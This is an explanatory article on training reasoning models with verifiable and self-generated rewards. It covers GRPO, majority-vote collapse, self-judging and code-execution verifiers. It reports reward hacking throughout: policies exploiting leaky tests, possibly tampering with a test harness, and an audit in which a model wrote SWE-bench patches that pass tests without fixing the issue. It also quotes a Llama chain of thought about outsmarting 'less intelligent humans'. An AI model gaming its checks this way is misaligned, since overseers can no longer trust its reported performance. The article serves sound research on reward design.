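# Grounding rewards in self-improving reasoning models, and the limits of verifiable feedback

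## How a reasoning model learns from problems it sets itself

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers build this ability largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a procedure scores each attempt, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. People usually supply both the problems and the means of scoring. In a newer family of methods, the model also writes the problems, and in some of them it grades the answers too, so training can continue with little or no human material. But a score is only a proxy for the ability the developer wants, and if nothing outside the model constrains it, the score can rise while the model gets worse. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a training loop therefore needs to know what outside the model constrains the score and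 how reliable those constraints are.

### The RLVR loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. For a language model, the actions are successive pieces of text, and the policy is the model being trained. Its responses are sampled, so the same model given the same problem ten times will usually write ten different responses, some right and some wrong. Each sampled response to a problem is called a rollout. A verifier assigns each rollout a number, called the reward.

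*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a short, repeated cycle. The policy samples a group of responses to a problem. The verifier compares each one with a reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests, and gives it 1 or 0. The algorithm then updates the policy before the next batch. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may be a short program that finds the final answer in the response and compares it with the key. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code on test cases. In both cases it checks only the outcome, so the policy can use any method, and a response that reaches the right number through faulty steps gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

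The usual objective also contains a restraint. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, writes it as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right]$$

Here v(x, y) is the reward for response y to problem x, which in that recipe is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the model as it stood before this training, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. When the developers lowered β, the policy moved further and its average score across a broad set of benchmarks typically fell. The penalty thus helps protect abilities that the verifier never tests.

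### Scoring a rollout against its group

A reward of 1 carries little information alone. On an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one a single success may be worth a great deal of attention. The algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath model, drops the second network and uses the other rollouts for the same problem instead. Each rollout i receives an advantage:

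$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If 2 of the 8 rollouts in a group pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the two passing rollouts more probable and the six failing ones less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability beyond a set range in one round of updates.

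| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in group |

These values use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by 7 instead of 8, gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the 2-pass group, and *OR Else* notes that the choice of convention affects the estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation is a contested design choice. It doubles the raw differences in an evenly split group and roughly triples them in a group with one pass, so it gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among GRPO's biases, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the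 division out.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all rollouts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, reports that the number of fully solved problems keeps rising during training, which leaves fewer useful ones in each batch. It therefore samples more problems than the batch needs and discards those with a pass rate of 0 or 1. This keeps the batches full but requires extra sampling, and because it adds no new problems, a fixed set still runs out of useful ones.

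### From board games to RLVR

Self-play is older than the language models that now use it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program that started from random play and was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It trained on its own games, using the rules to score each one as a loss, draw or win. The trained chess version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine. Language has no equivalent rules for scoring answers, and early self-training for language models relied on answer keys written by humans. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write reasoning for questions with known answers, trained it on only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Progress stalled once the model stopped solving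 new questions, because it learned nothing from the ones it failed. They therefore gave the model the correct answers to those questions and had it reason backwards. A model with 6 billion parameters then reached 72.5% on a commonsense test, against 73.0% for one thirty times larger. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November 2024 and used PPO to train on about 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following problems. The gains were modest. Its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics, while its 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in January 2025. In the version published later that year, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report applying GRPO to a base model, with 16 rollouts per question and no human-written reasoning to imitate. The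 model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Proposer and solver

All of the language-model work in that history still relied on questions that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a self-play system built on code execution, gives two reasons to remove that dependence. First, high-quality human examples are scarce, and the effort of producing them may become unsustainable as models improve. Second, in a hypothetical future where AI surpasses human intelligence, it may learn little from human-written tasks. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about answers: once a model matches the experts in a field, reliable labels become hard to obtain at any price. *DAPO*'s observation about solved problems offers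 some empirical support for the scarcity argument. But having a model write its own problems relieves only the shortage of problems, and training still requires a way to determine which answers are right.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, set out such a loop for a simple task, predicting what a Python program will print. It has two roles, a proposer that sets problems and a solver that answers them. As is common, one model plays both, with a different prompt for each. A round runs like this:

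1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program on that input. If the run succeeds, the output becomes the right answer.
3. A data gate decides whether the problem may enter the training pool. The strict version admits only programs that run successfully and give the same output on two runs.
4. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output, in a group of 16 rollouts.
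5. Both roles receive rewards, and GRPO updates the model.

The solver earns its reward by predicting correctly. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate, estimated from eight fresh rollouts, so a problem the solver gets right six times out of eight earns the proposer 0.25, and one it gets right twice earns 0.75. As the solver improves, old kinds of problem earn the proposer less, so it has to propose harder ones. However, a problem the solver never gets right earns the full 1 even if it is broken, for instance because the program's output varies from run to run. A strict filter keeps most broken problems out of the pool.

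### Grounded and intrinsic rewards

In the loop just described, the interpreter's output determines whether the solver was right. The reward is therefore grounded, meaning that it depends on something outside the model. This can be a person, but it can also be an executed program, a checked proof or a retrieved document. He and colleagues also include the next words of ordinary unlabelled text, which a developer can use to score a model's predictions.

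An intrinsic reward comes from the model's own outputs or confidence. Pu and colleagues tested a common version in which each rollout earns the share of its group that gives the same answer. If a program prints 42, and 4 of 16 rollouts predict 42 while the other 12 predict 41, the grounded reward is 1 for each of the four and 0 for the rest. Under the GRPO formula, this gives advantages of +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The intrinsic reward is 0.25 for each of the four and 0.75 for each of the twelve, which gives the same advantages with their signs reversed, −1.73 for the right answers and +0.58 for the wrong ones. If the twelve had been right, both rewards would have reinforced the same answers. An intrinsic reward thus assumes that agreement, or confidence, goes with correctness, and the success of self-graded training depends on how long that assumption holds.

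### When the check is wrong

Grounding determines where a reward comes from, but it does not make the reward correct. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on training language models, illustrates a coding reward with an exercise to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The reward is 1 if the function returns 55 for n = 10. A function that adds the numbers from 1 to n also returns 55 and earns the reward, but for n = 5 it returns 15 instead of 5. This is a false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Adding a test at n = 1 would not catch the error, because the correct answer there is also 1, but a test at n = 2 would.

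The problem in this example is low coverage, meaning that the verifier tests only a small share of what matters about the task. Real test suites have the same weakness in milder form. Gupta and Joshi cite work that expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, eightyfold. Measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k rollouts solves, fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%.

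A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares strings and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In the Fibonacci exercise, some programmers may start the sequence at 0, which makes the tenth number 34, and their function fails the test. The exercise does not specify the starting number, so it is unclear whether the verifier is wrong to reject their answer. This is a specification error, a fault in what the verifier is set up to check, and a more accurate checker would not fix it.

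GRPO cannot distinguish a false positive from a real success. If one of the two passes in the earlier group of eight is the adding function, it receives the same +1.73 as the correct program. The harm depends on whether the policy can repeat the false positive. The sum and the Fibonacci number coincide at n = 10 by luck, so a policy that learned to add numbers would gain nothing on the next exercise. An exploitable false positive is one that the policy can learn to produce at will, for example because responses with a certain feature are accepted on many problems. Training then reinforces that feature and may lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. Guo and colleagues say they did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited during large-scale training. For general tasks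 such as writing, where they had no rule to apply, they used a learned model of human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

### Where the loop touches the world

A training loop can rely on something outside the model at four points: when it admits problems, determines the right answer, checks a response against that answer, and measures progress. In Pu and colleagues' strict setting, the interpreter admits the problems and determines the answers, and the check compares two values. A loop can also be grounded at some of these points without being grounded at all of them. The same group ran loops in which the interpreter still admitted the problems but agreement among rollouts set the solver's reward, which left the reward ungrounded.

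The answer key and the check that compares answers against it can fail separately. The comparison can be too strict even when the key is correct, as with "0.5", and a correct comparison can still give the wrong verdict if the key is wrong or lists only one of several acceptable answers. Gupta and Joshi add that in loops where the policy can run code, it may gain access to the verifier or its surroundings and alter the check itself.

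Progress needs its own outside measure because any fault in the other three also affects the training reward. Pu and colleagues scored their models on tasks derived from public coding benchmarks, which the proposer had no part in writing. *Tulu 3* held out a group of benchmarks during development and used them only on finished models. Its training runs show why this precaution is useful even with human-written problems and simple rule-based checks. The reward rose steadily in all three training areas, and so did test scores in each area, but the average across all evaluations did not always rise.

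## What happens when the model grades itself

Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers take work to build, and many questions have none, so the first decision in building a training loop is whether the reward needs an outside check. Several groups have trained models without an outside check, basing the reward on the model's own answers, confidence or judgement. On a few dozen problems, or over a short run, this can work nearly as well as training with an answer key. Over long runs on thousands of problems, accuracy has usually collapsed, often while the reward was still rising.

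### Votes, confidence and self-judgement

The most common intrinsic reward is a majority vote. The policy answers a problem many times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one becomes the label. In the usual version, each rollout that matches the label gets a reward of 1 and every other rollout gets 0. Pu and colleagues tested a softer version, in which a rollout's reward depends on the share of the group that gave the same answer. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics. Many general tasks have no suitable criterion for a vote, as He and colleagues point out.

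Confidence rewards need no comparison between answers. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Self-certainty measures how far this distribution is from a uniform one, in which all tokens would be equally likely, and averages the distance over the response:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

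Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, U is the uniform distribution and π is the policy. The reward is higher when the model gives some tokens much more probability than others at most steps, whichever tokens those are. Other confidence rewards use the entropy (spread) of the model's token distribution or the probability of the whole response.

In self-judging, a second prompt asks the model whether a given solution is correct. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a model write eight solutions to each logic puzzle and judge each solution 16 times. They counted a solution as good if the model approved it in at least 60% of the judgments and as bad if the model rejected it in at least 60%. They discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones.

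### A popular wrong answer

Suppose a policy answers a problem 16 times. The correct answer is 24, which four rollouts give. Ten give 18, one gives 6, and one gives 30. The table shows each rollout's reward and GRPO advantage under the two kinds of vote and under an answer key.

| Answer | Rollouts | Share of group | Advantage | Majority vote | Advantage | Answer key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
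| 18 (wrong) | 10 | 10/16 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 24 (right) | 4 | 4/16 | −0.96 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6 and 30 (wrong) | 1 each | 1/16 | −1.82 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

Both votes make 18 more likely and 24 less likely, so 18 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle as the characteristic failure of vote-based training. Sampling more rollouts does not break it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a vote's error into two parts. One is chance variation, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The other is bias in the answer the policy truly gives most often, and the paper concludes that this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

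The majority answer is often wrong on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which it was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on 73.33% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition.

### Gains on a few dozen problems

The best-known success of self-grading was also on AIME 2024. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it will be tested on, but without their answers. For each question, the vote was taken over 64 rollouts, and the model trained on 32 of them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500.

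How well the method worked depended on what the model could already do. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When the researchers split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a smaller model on each level separately, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. Gupta and Joshi warn that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen both mathematics benchmarks before, and that even random rewards raise its score on MATH-500.

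At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The reward depends only on whether a rollout's answer matches the label, so a wrong answer correctly gets 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. The untrained model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. On a problem with a wrong label, then, roughly 17% of rollouts wrongly got 1, a few correct ones wrongly got 0, and the rest got the right reward. If all rewards are correct on 37% of problems and about 83% are correct on the other 63%, the overall figure is about 90%, close to the 92% that Zuo and colleagues measured.

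The 92% accuracy overstates how useful the reward was. On a benchmark where the model solves 12.9% of problems, giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time but would give the model nothing to learn from. When the label is wrong, every rollout that receives a reward of 1 has a wrong answer. The useful signal came from the 37% of problems where the vote was correct.

### Collapse on thousands of problems

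Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the same kind of reward to the same model on ordinary training sets. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past AIME competitions, the model's peak accuracy on other competitions was essentially the same as when it trained with an answer key. With DAPO's harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with the answer key, and then fell sharply. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way when the model trained on the MATH problems for more than two passes.

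When the model collapsed, its reward jumped. It had started producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a majority-vote reward because every answer to a question then matches the majority.

He et al. tested whether better engineering could avoid this. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems with five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, reward accuracy (the share of rewards that an answer key would also have given) fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

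Some of the usual remedies did little or made matters worse. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Taking more rollouts made the vote more reliable but also strengthened its effect on training. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer completed a full pass without collapsing. The type of reward affected how the model failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly.

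The number of training problems made the clearest difference. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more consistently collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the policy soon settles on one answer per problem, so all rollouts earn the same reward and learning stops. On a large set, they suggest, there are always problems on which the rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing the policy towards agreement.

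He and colleagues also found that the collapse can help developers choose a base model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from later training with an answer key. In their comparison, a short run to the point of collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training and needed no labels.

### Sharpening what the policy already prefers

The leading explanation for both the gains and the failures is that intrinsic rewards sharpen the policy, making its existing preferences stronger without adding knowledge. He and colleagues prove a version of this for majority voting on a single problem. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If one round of training fully optimised the vote reward, with a KL penalty of strength β measured from the policy at the start of the round, the new probability would be

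$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With β = 1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the wrong answer in the table above would rise from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, and the right answer would fall from 25% to 12%, 5% and 2%. Real updates shift the probabilities in the same direction, but by less. As long as the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, the policy ends up giving that answer every time.

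Results from two studies fit this account. On AIME 2024, accuracy would have ended at about 37% if the model had settled on its initial majority answer for every problem, and Zuo et al. measured 40.2%. He et al. used an entropy reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's most probable answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had.

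Experiments by Qi and colleagues also test whether self-grading only sharpens a model. In their puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out which. If self-grading only sharpens, the model should answer correctly more often in a single attempt, but the set of puzzles it can solve in many attempts should hardly grow. Three rounds of self-judged training raised Gemma 3 4B's single-attempt accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

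Sharpening can also destroy abilities without lowering average accuracy, so a developer who watches only the average would miss the loss. Suppose a model solves ten problems 20% of the time and another five 60% of the time. If after training it always fails the first ten and always solves the other five, the expected number of correct answers stays at five, even though the model can no longer solve ten of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which, across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

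But the single-problem account is incomplete, because training on one problem also affects others. He and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems. Before training, its majority answer over 1,024 attempts was right 50.8% of the time. After vote training, its single attempts were right 68.1% of the time, though sharpening each problem separately could not have raised accuracy above 50.8%. In another run, they trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly every majority answer was wrong, and scores on other competition problems still improved. They suggest that the model became more decisive in general, which helps wherever its preferred answer is right. They also cite work that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format.

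The single-problem account also doesn't explain why the model collapses into one answer for every question. If each problem settled on its own majority answer, accuracy would end at the level of the initial vote, which is usually above the starting point. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to a tendency that all problems share. With N training problems, each problem sharpens at a rate proportional to 1/N, but the shared tendency grows at a rate that does not depend on N, so it dominates on a large set. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared component prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The paper also identifies an opposing effect, in which sharpening carries over between problems and more data can stop being harmful. The limit of 128 problems is therefore unlikely to apply everywhere.

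### How good the model is at judging

How much self-judging helps depends heavily on how well the model judges. Qi and colleagues gave models 50 correct and 50 incorrect puzzle solutions. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model approved 16 of the correct solutions and 15 of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information, and self-judged training raised its accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4% at best. The 4-billion-parameter model approved 26 correct solutions and 21 incorrect ones, which was enough for substantial gains. Its best result, 44.8%, came from training on easy puzzles first and harder ones second. The same schedule reached 53.3% with an answer key instead of self-judging. The 44.8% somewhat overstates how well self-judging works without labels, because it is the best result from four approval thresholds, and choosing the best threshold requires labelled puzzles. Results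 across the four ranged from 40.1% to 44.8%.

The gap between self-grading and training with the answer key nearly closed for a model with 12 billion parameters. The model criticised and revised its own solutions over several turns, then was trained to prefer the corrected versions to the faulty ones before them. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with the answer key and 47.5% before training. However, each round of these experiments built a fixed set of preferences and trained on it, so the model did not receive the long, continuous feedback that led to collapse elsewhere.

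Self-judging is more likely to work when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression that works takes search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. When the model's own verdicts served as the reward, their accuracy dipped at around 200 steps and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% to over 80%. A base model without that training improved with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

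### Making intrinsic rewards more stable

Supporters of intrinsic rewards argue that collapse comes from how the reward is designed, and that a better design can prevent it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to taking the reward from the policy being trained and basing it on a single version of each question. It proposes taking the reward from a source separate from the current policy and comparing answers across different versions of the data, such as a rephrased question. These changes make it harder for a policy that has drifted towards a convenient answer to reinforce that answer. Other methods give weak votes less weight. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if it meets strict agreement criteria, and otherwise uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

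Shafayat and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for this side. When they took the labels once from the untrained model and kept them fixed, training stayed stable and performed about as well as it did with constantly updated votes. When they trained on only the third of the DAPO problems with the strongest majorities, the model avoided collapse for three passes and performed comparably to one trained on the full set with an answer key. Neither method used an answer key. A developer planning a run of limited length may only need to delay collapse past the end of the run.

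Keeping the source of the reward fixed does not always help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used self-certainty as the reward, in which the policy learned to exploit a frozen copy of the model by about step 100, while a scorer updated along with the policy resisted exploitation for 150 steps. A likely reason is that a frozen scorer rewards any text it can predict confidently, whereas a fixed label specifies one answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers without an outside signal delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

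Self-play makes that weakness more serious because the proposer influences how reliable the votes are. In R-Zero, a proposer and solver system that starts without human-written problems, the solver learns from its own majority votes. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50%. These problems are neither too easy nor too hard, but the solver's majority answer is also least reliable on them. The labels are therefore likely to become less accurate as the proposer moves to harder problems, and this decline can't be detected from the votes.

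### How little outside checking is enough

Self-grading fails mainly when a popular answer is wrong, so an outside check can provide much of its benefit by testing only the popular answer. JURY-RL, one of the methods in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, takes a majority vote and then tries to prove the winning answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with an answer key, and results were similar for two other models. The check has to translate each answer into a formal statement before proving it, and its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

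Even a much weaker check can help if it only adjusts the vote. According to the survey, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* weighted votes using a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39%. This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made training worse.

Human labels can also be sparse, provided they go to the right problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random. The timing of outside checks may also matter. In the two-stage puzzle training of Qi and colleagues, using the answer key only in the second, harder stage gave 53.3%, the same as using it in both stages. Using it only in the first, easier stage gave 48.0%.

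## Using code execution as the source of reward

A Python interpreter can check every rollout in a training run with little compute and no human labels, and the result does not depend on which answer the policy is most likely to give. This removes the main weakness of self-grading, but coverage is still a problem. Running a program on one input shows exactly what it outputs for that input, but most useful programming work has to be checked with tests, which show only how a program behaves on the inputs they use.

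### Three problems from one program

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), the system that Zhao and colleagues built, stores each problem as a triplet: a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. Hiding a different part of the triplet produces a different type of problem. Take this function, which adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)
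```

For the input [3, 4, 7, 10] it returns 14. The triplet yields three problems:

1. In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. Only 14 is right.
2. In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The interpreter runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so [14] and [2, 12] pass as well as the original list.
3. In induction, the solver has to write the program. The proposer supplies several inputs and a short message about the program, and the interpreter computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also reproduce the hidden half.

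The hidden pairs are needed because many programs can fit a few examples. Suppose the visible pairs are [3, 4, 7, 10] → 14, [5] → 0 and [1, 8] → 8. A program that adds the second number, the fourth and so on fits all three. On the hidden pair [6, 1] → 6, it returns 1 and fails. A clear message would also rule out this program, but AZR doesn't constrain the message, so a vague one can leave the problem ambiguous.

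Training starts from a single triplet, whose function returns its input unchanged. The proposer then receives a few earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different. For deduction and abduction problems, the data gate checks that the program runs and that two runs give the same output, as Pu and colleagues' strict gate does. It also rejects programs that use any package on a barred list, which covers packages that could harm the system running them.

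The two-run check catches only some unstable programs. A program that returned one value 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would still give matching outputs 82% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computation.

As in Pu and colleagues' loop, the proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate, which is the share of the solver's attempts that pass. If the solver passes 2 of 8 attempts at any of the three problems above, the proposer earns 0.75. But if every attempt fails, the proposer earns 0 here instead of 1, which removes the most direct incentive to propose impossible problems.

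The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a malformed one. The check compares values rather than strings, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. Unlike GRPO, AZR compares each reward with the batch average for the same role and type of problem. If half the deduction answers in a batch are right and the rest are wrong but well formed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so every right answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one has −1, however hard the problem was. Under GRPO, if two of eight attempts at a problem passed, each of those two would have an advantage of +1.73.

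### What AZR gained, and from where

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in this way. Its overall average, which gives equal weight to coding and mathematics, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in their comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated examples. Only the reinforcement learning used no curated data, as the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human-written code.

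Most of the rise came from mathematics. The coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6, mostly because of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style problems, where the score rose from 19.9 to 31.7. Scores on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of Python exercises, rose by 3.0 and 0.3 points. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems.

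All three types of problem seem to matter. The general-purpose 7B model's overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8 without induction, and to 43.3 with deduction alone. Training the proposer mattered less. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and the current model wrote problems without being rewarded for them, the score was 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026), which tests a different reward for proposers, includes an independent rerun of AZR with similar results. Over three runs, AZR raised the coder model's average on three coding benchmarks from 46.6 to 56.9, and a single run that trained only the solver reached 55.0. On mathematics, the solver-only run did slightly better than AZR, 48.0 against 47.7. So about four-fifths of the coding gain came from practice on problems with reliable answers, without training the model to pose them.

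The method has clear limits. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they offer little guidance on how the method would work at the frontier. The determinism check excludes programs that use randomness, which Zhao and colleagues hope to include later. The interpreter also limits what a model can learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master the language but would not acquire the knowledge contained in real software projects.

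Zhao and colleagues also report a worrying chain of thought from the Llama version, in which the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single passage is weak evidence of anything more than odd text. But AZR's reward depends on the answer and its format, so it does not directly reward or penalize the content of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

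### What unit tests miss

Verification covers deduction completely, because each problem concerns one program and one input. In induction and ordinary programming, the function must work on every valid input, but the verifier tries only a few. The eightyfold expansion of HumanEval's tests showed that a small suite can accept many wrong programs. MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task, and its extended version has 105.4. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the base-model samples that the extended tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these samples were wrong, so the extended tests also rejected some correct programs.

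*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether training on such leaky tests produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi trained models on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs in each of two groups. Rollouts in one group earned their reward by passing the original tests, and rollouts in the other by passing the extra tests from the extended version. Everything else was the same. They report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

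This is probably because the false positives were not exploitable. A wrong program that passes three tests usually does so because of something specific to that task, such as an untested edge case, whereas a correct program passes both suites. Learning to program properly therefore remains the most dependable way to earn the reward, unless the same trick works on many tasks. But even harmless false positives distort measurement. A developer who compared these two groups by training reward would see an eight-point advantage that did not exist.

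The result comes from short, self-contained functions. Larger software tasks give a policy more ways to satisfy tests without completing the task, and in some environments the policy can also tamper with the test harness.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench is the best-known collection of larger tasks. Each comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking tests that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals. SWE-bench is mainly a benchmark, but developers use the same format to train agents.

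Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the issue. Gupta and Joshi, citing the first version of this audit, report that the model found a known-incorrect patch on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Rajan's November 2026 revision lowers the figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix or a trivial rewording of it.

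The revised audit runs each passing patch beside the human reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and looks for differences. The share of tasks with such a patch depends heavily on the attacker and on which differences count:

| Attacker | Differs on any tested input | Differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
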